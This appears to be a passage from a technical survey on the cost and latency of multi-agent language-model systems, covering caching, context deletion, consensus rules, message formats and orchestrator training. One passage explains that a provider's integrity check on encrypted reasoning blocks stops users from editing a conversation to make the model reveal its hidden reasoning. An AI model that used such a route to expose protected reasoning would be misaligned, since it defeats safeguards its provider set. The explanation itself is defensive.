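Caching saves the most when one agent makes many calls and each adds a little to a long history. For example, the eight-agent coding teams that Destefanis and Aste studied reread about 10.5 million tokens of stored context per run. At the list prices for their model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, those tokens would cost $3.15 from the cache and $31.50 as fresh input. The direct messages the agents wrote came to about 16 cents.

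Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of 8,058 sessions with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Even at a tenth of the input price, those tokens made up about 60% of the bill.

Lumer and colleagues measured the savings directly with research agents that searched the web to answer difficult questions. They tested two OpenAI models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, running 40 sessions per model for each way of caching. Every session began with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. They controlled what the provider could reuse by inserting random identifiers at chosen points, which broke the match with the cached text.

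| Model | Cost reduction with the best method | Reduction in wait for the first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 6% |

Caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much money as caching the whole conversation. It was also faster with GPT-4o, where caching everything made the wait for the first token 9% longer than with no caching. Lumer and colleagues suggest that storing search results that would not be reused added overhead.

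I would not apply that advice to a debate with full transcripts. Fixed instructions made up much of the input in these sessions, but in the running example 99% of the input is messages, which the agents reread. The reported savings may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers filled the cache before each test and recorded those writes separately. The models are now old, and cached input has become cheaper since.

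### Faulty caching in agent software

These savings depend on the program building its inputs correctly, and Zhang and colleagues found that popular agent software often gets this wrong. They examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten open-source agent applications. In 108 of them (90%), the software gave no error and the model still answered normally. In most cases, the only sign was a higher bill or a slower response.

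Code that turned caching on only for certain model names caused 37 defects, because new or renamed models lost caching. Another 41 came from inputs whose opening text changed between calls. The agent program goose, for example, put the current time in its opening instructions, which made every input different. In Hermes-Agent, another program, a component that rebuilt the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%. PrivateGPT, which answers questions about private documents, had a similar problem to goose's until its developers gave the model the date without the time.

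In nine more cases, the program changed text it had already sent. OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation after three turns, presumably to save tokens, and each removal forced the provider to process the later text again.

The study includes only defects that somebody noticed and fixed, so the true share of silent failures may be higher than 90%. The most direct check for them is the cached-token count that the provider returns with each response. In the running example with separate caches, each agent's call in round 4 should show about 64,500 cached tokens out of 96,500. It's safer to read this number from the provider's raw response than from the application's display, because 23 of the defects were errors in how the software counted or showed cache use.

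Zhang and colleagues also built CacheLint, a tool that searches source code for such mistakes. In 571 other projects, it found 32 defects that they confirmed by hand and raised five false alarms. Developers had fixed 18 of the defects by the time of writing. CacheLint examines one call at a time, so it can't detect when a program reorders messages between rounds or edits old ones, which are the mistakes I'd worry about most in a debate.

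### When deleting old context costs more than keeping it

Deleting old text makes later inputs shorter, but it also breaks the cache for everything after the deletion. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when it pays. Suppose a program deletes $B$ tokens, $S$ cached tokens come after them, and $R$ calls remain. If a cached token costs a fraction $c$ of a fresh one, deletion saves money when

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

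The left side is what it would have cost to read the deleted text from the cache in the remaining calls. The right side is the one-time extra cost of processing the later text again.

In one example, a program deletes 1,000 tokens that come before another 5,000, and cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input. The later 5,000 tokens must then be processed once at the fresh price, so the deletion pays for itself only after 45 more calls. With Fable 5.2, whose cached input costs one-fortieth as much as fresh input, it would take 195 calls, or 245 including the charge for caching the later text again for five minutes.

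Yang and colleagues tested a common way to save tokens on coding agents that fix reported software bugs. The method keeps the latest ten tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder, which changes an old part of the input on almost every turn. Across 201 tasks, it reduced the cost by 19% and 25% for two open-weight models when cached and fresh input had the same price. When cached input was a tenth of the price of fresh input, the method raised the cost by 116% and 87%.

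Most of that increase came from the broken cache, but the agents also sometimes went back to look for information that the program had removed. The researchers then tried deleting in batches, and only when their rule predicted a saving. With the same two models, this cost about the same as deleting nothing. In a different agent program, it lengthened runs from 92 to 116 steps and raised costs by 9.6%.

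None of the 33 combinations tested was cheaper than leaving the history alone across the whole range of current provider prices, though some saved money at particular prices. With GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, deleting by the rule cut costs by about 13% when cached input cost a tenth of fresh input. Longer runs have more calls in which to recover the cost of deleting. The experiments used smaller open-weight models with reasoning turned off and didn't include cache-write charges, so the percentages probably won't hold for a current commercial model.

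Adding text to an agent's context also raises the cost of every later call, because each call includes that text again. When Yang and colleagues gave agents relevant code at the start, the agents searched 18% to 34% less but cost 33% to 42% more, with no measurable improvement in the number of bugs fixed. Background documents that a developer gives to every agent in a team would add to the cost in the same way.

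Dropping old rounds from a debate costs less than dropping old tool results from a coding agent's history. In a debate, the text after the deleted messages is mostly the new round's messages, which the provider has to process anyway, so $S$ is close to zero. Deletion then doesn't raise the bill, but it also saves little, as the eight-cent differences in the table above suggest. If the agents use tools, a long history of tool results may follow the old messages, and the rule matters again.

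*Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty on 100 web-research tasks with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarising the history when it reached 48,000 tokens cut costs by about 7% but lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

Their alternative leaves the text in place but removes the old tool results from the KV cache. The model can no longer look back at those results, but it can still use the keys and values it has already computed for later text. Across three models and four sets of tasks, this cost 27.7% less on average than summarising at a higher threshold, and scores rose by 1.7 points. The saving is estimated from list prices. The method requires control over the cache, so for now it is mainly an option for developers who run open-weight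 models on their own servers.

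## Estimating how long the rounds will take

In a debate with synchronized rounds, no agent can start a new round until every agent has finished the previous one. The slowest agent therefore sets the length of each round. If agent $i$ reads $u_{i,r}$ uncached tokens and writes $w_{i,r}$ tokens, including reasoning, in round $r$, the debate takes

$$\text{time} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \max_i \left( \frac{u_{i,r}}{v_{\text{in}}} + \frac{w_{i,r}}{v_{\text{out}}} + d_{i,r} \right)$$

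where $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$ are the prefill and decoding speeds in tokens per second, and $d_{i,r}$ is the time the call spends on the network and in the provider's queue.

### Timing the four-agent debate

Suppose, for illustration, that the model reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 80, with no network delay. In the running example, the four agents write at the same time, and each writes 8,000 tokens per round, which takes 100 seconds. Four rounds of writing therefore take 400 seconds. With full traces and a latest-round history, each agent reads 98,000 tokens over the whole debate, which takes about 10 seconds.

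| Message | Reading, latest round | Reading, full transcript | Writing | Total, latest round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | 9.8 s | 19.4 s | 400 s | 409.8 s |
| Summary | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 422.5 s | 423.4 s |
| Answer only | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 400 s | 400.2 s |

These times assume no caching. If each agent has its own cache, reading the full transcript takes about as long as reading only the latest round.

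In this example, summaries make the debate $2.56 cheaper at Fable 5.2's prices but 13.6 seconds longer. Writing 600 extra tokens adds 7.5 seconds to each exchange, while reading four summaries instead of four traces saves about 3 seconds. Because the agents read in parallel, only the four messages that a single agent reads add to the delay, although the bill covers all 16 copies in each exchange.

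With a latest-round history, a summary of $s$ tokens saves time over a trace of $m$ tokens when

$$\frac{N(m-s)}{v_{\text{in}}} > \frac{s}{v_{\text{out}}}$$

Summaries are slower in the example, but changing any one number far enough makes them faster. They are faster if they are shorter than about 250 tokens, if the traces are longer than about 19,400 tokens, if there are at least 11 agents, or if the model writes more than about 200 tokens per second. With an uncached full transcript, summaries are faster from six rounds on, because agents reread every old message. If the model's visible answer is already a short explanation, the program can send that without any extra writing.

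The margin is small enough that effects the formula leaves out could also reverse it. Each decoding step reads the whole KV cache, so a longer input slows decoding. If 32,000 tokens of traces slowed decoding by 5%, summaries would be faster.

Measured speeds can also favour traces more than my round numbers do. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,300 to 20,300 input tokens and 37 to 74 output tokens per second over a week of serving a model with 120 billion parameters. Its estimates use 15,000 and 50. At those speeds, a 600-token summary takes 12 seconds to write and saves 2 seconds of reading, and the debate with full traces takes nearly 11 minutes.

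### The longest chain of dependent calls

Cost and delay add up differently. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *TAMAS*, treat a multi-agent system as a graph of calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output. Then

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{all calls}} c(o), \qquad \text{delay} = \max_{\text{paths } p} \sum_{o \in p} t(o)$$

where $c(o)$ and $t(o)$ are the cost and duration of call $o$. The path with the largest total time is called the critical path. Making a call off that path cheaper or shorter lowers the bill without bringing the answer any sooner.

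In the running example, the agents write 128,000 tokens, but only 32,000 lie on the critical path. Removing one of the four agents would cut the output by a quarter but barely change the delay, while removing one of the four rounds would cut both by about a quarter. Sixteen independent samples would contain as many tokens as the debate and finish in 100 seconds if the server could run them all at full speed. That condition matters, since Ferreira and colleagues' three-round debates took only 1.61 times as long as self-consistency on a workstation with two graphics cards.

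The number of output tokens on the critical path predicts the delay well. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks.

Many agents don't work in rounds, but the same calculation applies. Zarov and colleagues give each agent its own clock, which advances when the agent reads new input, writes output or uses a tool. A new agent's clock starts at the time on its lead's clock. When an agent receives a message, its clock moves forward to the time the message was sent, if that is later. The delay is the latest time on any clock at the end.

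They used this method to compare different ways of spending extra computation with their model, Avalon-M1-Mini. In one, a lead agent could bring in up to eight specialists. In another, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole team. Across 12 benchmarks the scores were similar, but the single agent took about three times as long. On olympiad-level proofs, for example, the single agent took 132 minutes per problem and the team took 48.

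Eight independent attempts, followed by a call to select one, took about 1.8 times as long as the team. The selecting call had to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight. Teams are a poor choice for short tasks, though. On medical conversations that took under three minutes, the team took three times as long as an ordinary single agent, mostly because of hiring and coordination. These times exclude queueing, so parallel work would probably save less time on a busy server.

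### Why the slowest agent takes longer than average

The estimate of 100 seconds per round assumes that all four agents write exactly 8,000 tokens. In practice, some write more, and the others wait for them. Even if every agent takes the same time on average, the slowest one in a given round usually takes longer than that average.

*Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutoring system that sends each student's question to three agents at once, which deal with the lecture video, the student's code and the lesson's goals. A fourth agent combines their replies, so it can't start until the last one arrives. Waiting for the slowest of three replies takes longer on average than waiting for one, which the paper explains with dice. One die averages 3.5, but the highest of three averages 4.96.

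In one test, about 100 real student questions were replayed on Google's servers at different levels of load. With ten simultaneous users on the standard service, each of the three agents had a median time of about 3 seconds, but the median wait for all three to finish was 4.0 seconds, 37% longer. On a priority service that costs 1.8 times as much, the difference was 27%. Part of this difference came from the video agent, which reads a lecture transcript and is usually slower than the others. Compared with the video agent's median, the wait for all three was 9% longer on the priority service and 33% longer on the standard one.

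The priority service also slowed down less under load. Its median response time stayed between 3.5 and 4.0 seconds from one user to 50, while the standard service's rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 with 40. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides conclude that developers should reduce the variance of response times instead of the mean.

The length of a round depends on both the agents' average time and how much their times vary. Suppose the agents' times in the running example follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, and vary independently. The slowest of the four then takes about 121 seconds on average, so the four rounds take an average of 482 seconds instead of 400. Halving the standard deviation would save about 10 seconds per round, as would making every agent 10 seconds faster.

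Waiting after every round also takes longer than waiting once at the end. If the four agents each worked through four stages without waiting for the others, the last would finish after about 441 seconds. Synchronizing the rounds adds the other 41 seconds.

### Aegean and stopping when enough agents agree

The delays are much larger when a debate mixes different models. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed debates among GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The average times per round were:

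| Problems | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

On the AIME problems, a program that waits for every model spends more than five and a half minutes of each round waiting for the last one. The slowest model changes from round to round. On GSM8K, it was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%, so leaving out one slow model in advance wouldn't solve the problem.

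Ruan and colleagues built a system called Aegean, in which one agent acts as leader and sends the question to the others. As soon as a majority have replied, the leader sends their answers and reasoning to every agent for the next round. Aegean stops the debate when at least $\alpha$ agents have given the same answer in $\beta$ consecutive rounds, and the server then cancels any calls still running and frees their memory. With three agents, the default is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$.

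The second condition keeps Aegean from accepting a majority that is about to change. In one of the paper's examples, the agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. The majority has changed, so the count starts again, and Aegean accepts 13 only if it keeps its majority in the third round.

With commercial models, Aegean took 8.0 seconds per problem on GSM8K, compared with 49.2 for an ordinary debate. On AIME it took 26.4 seconds instead of 72.5. With models on the researchers' own server, the speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 20 times. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary debate's, with the largest loss on olympiad problems (from 49.5% to 47%). On AIME, both methods scored 60%.

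The factor of 20 mostly reflects an overloaded server. It was measured with AIME problems arriving at one per second and a limit of six rounds for the ordinary debate. Lowering that limit to four rounds made the ordinary debate seven times faster, far more than the reduction in work can explain, so most of the delay must have been queueing. The commercial speedups of 2.7 to 6.2 times are a better guide for developers who use a provider's models.

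Those speed-ups also combine two effects, because Aegean runs fewer rounds and avoids waiting within each round. A test with five local models on olympiad problems gives some idea of how much time stricter waiting rules add. The test took 1,346 seconds when three of the five models had to agree and 1,695 seconds when all five did, with accuracy of about 43% either way. The looser rule therefore took about 21% less time, including any time saved by running fewer rounds.

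The saving would be modest in the running example, where all the agents use the same model. Moving on after three of four replies would shorten an average round from 121 to 106 seconds under the bell-curve assumption.

### When agents agree on a wrong answer

Aegean's proof that its answers never get worse over time rests on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by letting a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, exchange solutions with DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 70% to 72%. This contradicts the strict version of the assumption, because Llama would have scored at least 70% if it had always matched the best solution it read, though Ruan and colleagues take the result as support.

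The test also used only one pair of models, with very different abilities. It provides little evidence about similar models that make the same mistake, which is a harder case for a system that can measure agreement but not correctness.

Requiring agreement to last more than one round removes some errors. On GSM8K, Aegean scored 85% when it accepted a majority after one round and about 98% when the majority had to last two. Requiring more rounds did not improve accuracy further. But if the agents share a mistake, they can keep agreeing on it for any number of rounds.

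Such mistakes are common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed in the first round. On three standard benchmarks, 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the answers were unanimous for 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Asking the model to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the consensus worked better, overturning 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Another round without new information may therefore do little except add delay.

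Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a large benchmark collection, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate pairs did so even more often. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other models' outputs. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, two agreeing agents would provide about as much as 1.7 independent ones.

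Discussion can also produce agreement without improving the answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave groups of agents the starting answers of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle. Full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points more common in the agent groups than in the human groups, depending on the comparison, and it did not correspond to higher accuracy.

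Before using a rule like Aegean's, a developer should check how often the answers the agents agree on are wrong, using questions that have known answers and are as hard as the real ones. The error rate on GSM8K, for example, is almost no help in predicting the error rate on MedXpertQA.

Agreement rules can also fail to save time. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) tested a different rule, which cut the time per problem from 42.2 to 12.1 seconds on GSM8K but raised it from 52.5 to 116.1 seconds on MMLU, where 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit.

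### Training an orchestrator to shorten the longest chain

A developer can train an orchestrator, which decides which calls to make and in what order, instead of cutting a fixed debate short. Shi and colleagues' system, LAMaS, trains a small network to choose the calls for each question and leaves the language model unchanged. The options include a single answer, three parallel attempts, a revision of an earlier solution and a program that runs code.

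During training, LAMaS penalizes each call according to how much time the longest path through it takes. If the whole answer takes 20 seconds, a call on the critical path receives the full time penalty, while a call whose longest path takes 5 seconds receives a quarter of it. The training also sets a minimum for average accuracy. Correct answers gain weight in the reward when accuracy falls below that minimum, and speed matters more when accuracy is above it.

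A second small network decides when to stop starting new calls. Each time a call finishes, it uses the question, the share of calls completed and how far the answers agree to estimate whether the remaining calls are worth starting. Unlike Aegean, it lets calls already in progress finish. Because it relies partly on agreement, it can also make the wrong decision when answers share a mistake.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini. The table compares LAMaS with self-consistency over five samples and with the fastest of three other trained multi-agent systems:

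| Benchmark | Self-consistency | LAMaS | Fastest other trained system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 89.9%, 10.6 s | 93.7%, 11.7 s | 93.3%, 32.3 s |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 86.3%, 20.4 s | 95.4%, 21.0 s | 93.4%, 47.3 s |
| Hard maths (MATH) | 51.9%, 27.6 s | 53.3%, 28.4 s | 50.8%, 60.7 s |
| Professional questions (MMLU-Pro) | 58.7%, 10.5 s | 66.3%, 14.8 s | 64.3%, 46.7 s |

LAMaS took less than half as long as the other trained systems and cost less than self-consistency on all four benchmarks. Training for speed explains only part of the speed advantage, because LAMaS was still faster than the other systems on every benchmark with the time penalty turned off. Turning the penalty on cut the delay by 19% to 41%. Adding the whole method to two of the other systems cut their delays by 27% to 39%. Those ranges are a more realistic estimate of what a developer could gain by adding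 the method to an existing system.

Without the accuracy minimum, the path weighting and the stopping network, subtracting time from the reward saved only 2% to 11% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a small model to split up its reasoning. One copy can hand parts of a problem to other copies, continue working, and collect their results later. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping several copies busy at once. They capped the second reward so that the model couldn't score highly just by creating work.

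On AIME problems, this method matched the 38.7% accuracy of a majority vote over four independent attempts, with a 28% shorter critical path. On an easier maths set, removing the reward for parallel work lengthened the critical path from about 1,460 to 1,930 decoding steps and lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 71.3%. Chi and colleagues measured the critical path in decoding steps, so these figures exclude network delays and server load.

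Zarov and colleagues limited each training run to two hours at first and about five hours by the end. They gave no explicit reward for speed, but a team that worked in parallel could earn more reward before time ran out. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, used a more direct reward for Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator can start up to 100 agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot rewarded parallel work but gradually reduced that reward during training. It also counted the steps on the critical path to distinguish real progress from padding.

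Running more agents at once doesn't guarantee a faster answer. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 made the most use of parallel agents, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used them slightly less. The time saved depended on how well the orchestrator avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

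## Choosing what to send: full reasoning, an answer, a summary or a structured record

The estimates so far are based on the number of tokens in a message, but a developer also has to decide what the message contains. If a short message leaves out a necessary fact, the agents may need extra rounds to recover it, which can use more tokens than the omission saved, or they may never recover it. The options also depend on the model, since some providers don't return the reasoning at all.

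### Which models return their reasoning

Users of the leading closed models can't forward full reasoning traces because they never receive them. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A developer can request a readable summary, but recent models leave the thinking field empty by default. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and summaries replaced it in the Claude 4 models.

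OpenAI lets a model reuse encrypted reasoning only from models in the same family. GPT-5.6 Luna can use reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but a GPT-5.5 model can't. If a developer switches families, OpenAI's interface leaves the incompatible reasoning out of the model's input.

An encrypted trace can't serve as a message to another agent either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that each thinking block is returned with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If a program moves agent A's block into agent B's conversation, the request fails or the interface removes the block, so B never receives it. Anthropic added the check to hinder distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output. Without the check, a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The check applies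 to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

The check can also cause errors in an ordinary debate with a latest-round history. If a program keeps one conversation per agent and deletes the round-1 messages before round 3, the text before the agent's round-2 thinking changes, and that thinking fails the check. Building a fresh input from plain text in each round avoids the problem. The agent loses its earlier reasoning, but in the running example the program also avoids sending the 96,000 tokens of returned traces.

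A closed-model agent can therefore send only its visible answer, the provider's summary of its reasoning, or an explanation that the developer asks it to write. Anthropic charges for the original reasoning but adds nothing for the provider's summary, so the agents in the running example would not have to write the 7,200 tokens of summaries that cost 29 cents. However, a different model writes the provider's summary, and the setting doesn't let the developer specify what it should keep.

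OpenAI offers reasoning summaries too, with settings called auto, concise and detailed. A user reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the concise setting had stopped returning text. A program that uses provider summaries as messages should therefore check that they aren't empty.

Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse to repeat their reasoning in the visible answer. It is safer to ask for the evidence and main steps that support the answer, which another agent is also most likely to need.

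Users of open-weight models can send any of these, including full traces. Another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, points out that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning. The experiments below all used open-weight models. Where their savings come from removing traces, users of closed models already have most of those savings because they can't send full traces.

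### Five kinds of message in two kinds of task

Huang and colleagues tested message content directly, with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used the Planner, Critic, Refiner and Solver pipeline described earlier, and a dialogue in which two agents had to combine evidence split between them.

In the dialogue, each question came with ten paragraphs. Two contained the necessary facts and eight were distractors. Each agent received five, including one of the two useful ones, so neither could reliably answer alone. The agents had up to eight turns and could stop early. The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which both require facts from more than one document. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

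They compared five kinds of message:

| Message | What the next agent reads | Split-evidence dialogue | Four-agent pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full content | Reasoning trace and visible output | Expensive and not the most accurate | Most expensive at every model size, and clearly behind the best |
| Concise generation | Output written with thinking mode off | Good | Weak |
| Conclusion only | Visible conclusion without the trace | Much weaker | Fairly good |
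| Brief summary | Short free-form account of the turn | Good in some runs with the 8B model, worse with larger ones | Good in some runs with the 8B model, worse with larger ones |
| Artifact only | The work product, such as a plan or a critique | Often the most accurate, at about three times the tokens | Cheap and competitive with larger models, weaker with the 8B model |

Concise generation and conclusion-only messages are both short, but they did well in opposite tasks. With concise generation, the agent doesn't reason at length before it writes, which hurt the pipeline, where the Solver depends on the quality of the plan and the critique. With conclusion-only messages, the agent reasons at full length, then the program discards the reasoning and sends only the conclusion. So for a pipeline, it makes sense to shorten agents' messages without shortening their reasoning.

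Conclusion-only messages work in the pipeline because the receiving agent already has everything else it needs. Every agent has the question, and the fixed order of roles establishes what each text is for. The Critic, for example, always receives a plan, and its role is to find faults in it. The conclusion here is also more than a bare answer, since a Planner's visible output is normally the plan itself.

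In the split-evidence dialogue, the receiver lacks half the facts. One test question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. One agent has a paragraph about *Arthur's Magazine*, and its partner has one about *First for Women*. The first agent can't tell which is older, so if it sends only a conclusion, it has to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Neither message tells the partner that *Arthur's Magazine* started in 1844. The partner also needs to know which fact is still missing.

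Artifact-only messages carried the facts, which explains their high accuracy. But the program had removed the surrounding remarks, including the cues agents use to recognize that a conversation is finished. The agents therefore talked for more turns and reread the growing history at each one, so artifact-only messages led to the highest token counts in the dialogue. A developer who measures only the length of each message would miss this effect.

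### PACT's action, state and result fields

Huang and colleagues used these findings to design PACT, a structured record with three fields. Each agent reasons as before, but only the record enters the shared history. In the magazine example, it looks like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | What the sender did, or what the next agent should do | Find the year *First for Women* began |
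| State | The evidence or observation behind the message | The sentence in the sender's documents that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844 |
| Result | The finding or product that others can build on | *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844, and the other date is still needed |

The original message had about 480 tokens and the record has about 40. More than 400 of the original tokens were reasoning trace, and the rest were a chatty note with a hedge about the date and a question about the other magazine. Deleting the trace alone would have produced most of the saving. The record also states the request and the evidence more directly than the note did.

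The researchers tested whether all three fields were necessary by removing fields from the record on HotpotQA with the 8B model. The full record scored 69.9 F1 and used 6,704 tokens per question. The score fell to 64.9 without the action field, 65.2 without the state field and 64.3 with only the result. Agents that received only the result also used 12.9% more tokens, even though each message was shorter, apparently because they wrote more text working out what to do with an unexplained result.

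The main comparison set PACT against three other designs. These are the results for the 32B model:

| Design | HotpotQA, F1 | Tokens | Pipeline tasks, mean accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| Free text, full history | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Free text, previous message only | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

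PACT matched debate with well under half the tokens on HotpotQA and about a fifth on the pipeline tasks. However, much of that difference comes from PACT making fewer calls (at most four, compared with at least 12 for debate) rather than from the format of its messages.

Free text with a full history is a better comparison because it uses the same agents and the same number of turns. Compared with that design, PACT used 46% fewer tokens on HotpotQA and scored 11 points higher. In the pipeline, it used 42% fewer tokens and scored nearly six points higher. Only part of the improvement comes from the format. In the pipeline, letting each agent read only the previous free-text message gave about two-thirds of PACT's accuracy gain and nearly four-fifths of its token saving. With the smaller models, this change gave between half and three-quarters of the accuracy gain but saved fewer tokens, and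 with the 8B model it slightly increased the token count.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. The 8B model outscored the 32B model under all four designs on both split-evidence benchmarks, which suggests that F1 partly reflects how the models phrase their answers. PACT's 1.2-point lead over debate on HotpotQA is much smaller than that effect. Debate also led by about three points with every model size on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

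### Structured records in coding agents

Huang and colleagues also added PACT to OpenHands and SWE-agent, two programs in which a model fixes software bugs by reading files, editing them and running commands. SWE-agent has only one agent, so the test there concerns what an agent should send to its own later calls. A small program between the agent and the model required a short record before every tool call, with fields for the required action, the observed state and the planned effect. It shortened earlier turns to the record and the tool call, and left the tool results unchanged.

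| Program | Bugs fixed, original | Bugs fixed, PACT | Tokens per fixed bug, original | Tokens per fixed bug, PACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 97 of 500 | 115 of 500 | 3.82 million | 3.43 million |
| SWE-agent | 128 of 500 | 121 of 500 | 2.46 million | 1.30 million |

In SWE-agent, input fell by half, from 314.6 million tokens to 156.0 million, while the agent fixed seven fewer bugs. In OpenHands, tokens per fixed bug fell by 10% because the agent fixed more bugs, but total use works out to about 6% higher. Both changes in the number of bugs fixed are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and the model, Qwen3-14B, is far weaker than current coding models.

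Halving the input would also save less money with a provider that discounts cached text, because most of the removed tokens would have come from the cache. Shortening the text this way has little effect on caching itself, because the program shortens each turn once, before the next call reads it, and doesn't change it afterward. The methods that Yang and colleagues tested changed old text repeatedly.

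### PaCoRe: many traces, with only the conclusions carried forward

PACT leaves the model unchanged, whereas *PaCoRe*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trains a model to make better use of short messages. They started with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen3 and applied it to hard maths and programming problems.

In the first round, the model writes many independent traces for the same problem, up to 32 in the largest setting. A program deletes each trace and keeps the conclusion that follows it. This conclusion is the visible response, so it can include a short worked solution as well as the final number. For each new attempt in the next round, the model receives the problem and all the conclusions, labeled as reference responses, with an instruction to analyze them and write a full solution. In the last round, the model makes a single attempt, and the conclusion of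 that attempt is the answer.

The largest setting makes 32 attempts in the first round, four in the second and one in the third. On HMMT 2025, a difficult maths contest for secondary-school students, these 37 attempts produced about 1.8 million tokens per problem, or roughly 48,500 each. Each second-round attempt reads all 32 conclusions from the first round, and the last attempt reads four, which makes 132 message copies in all. If each conclusion has 1,000 tokens, the copies add 132,000 input tokens. With output tokens priced at five times input tokens, reading the copies would cost about 1.5% as much as generating the 1.8 million tokens.

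Copying full traces 132 times would add about 6.4 million input tokens, but the model couldn't process them because three average traces exceed its limit of 131,072 tokens. When Hu and colleagues removed the deletion step, accuracy fell as they added computation, while the normal version kept improving.

This test doesn't show whether the model would do worse with full traces that fit. It had been trained only on conclusions, so full traces were unfamiliar as well as too long. Reading a trace can also sway a model, and the experiment can't separate that effect from those of length and unfamiliarity.

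The model was trained by reinforcement learning. In each exercise, it received a problem and 16 to 24 conclusions from the original model, and earned a reward if its solution was correct. A model could learn to copy the most common conclusion, so the researchers removed problems on which that would work too often. They kept maths problems on which fewer than nine of 24 conclusions were correct on average, and programming problems with fewer than 15. Later in training, they also removed problems that the model always or never solved when given the conclusions.

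During training, the model got better at finding a correct solution even when every conclusion it read was wrong. Voting or copying can't explain this improvement, though some of it could come from the model getting better at solving problems alone. On programming problems, the original model tended to ignore the conclusions and start again, so it gained little from extra attempts. Developers who send conclusions to a model without this training should check for the same behaviour, because they could be paying for messages that the agents don't use.

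Hu and colleagues compared PaCoRe with self-consistency on HMMT 2025:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-consistency | 4 | 82.3% | 193,000 |
| Self-consistency | 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| Self-consistency | 64 | 85.1% | 3.1 million |
| Self-consistency | 256 | 84.7% | 12.4 million |
| PaCoRe | 4, then 1 | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe | 16, then 1 | 92.9% | 869,000 |
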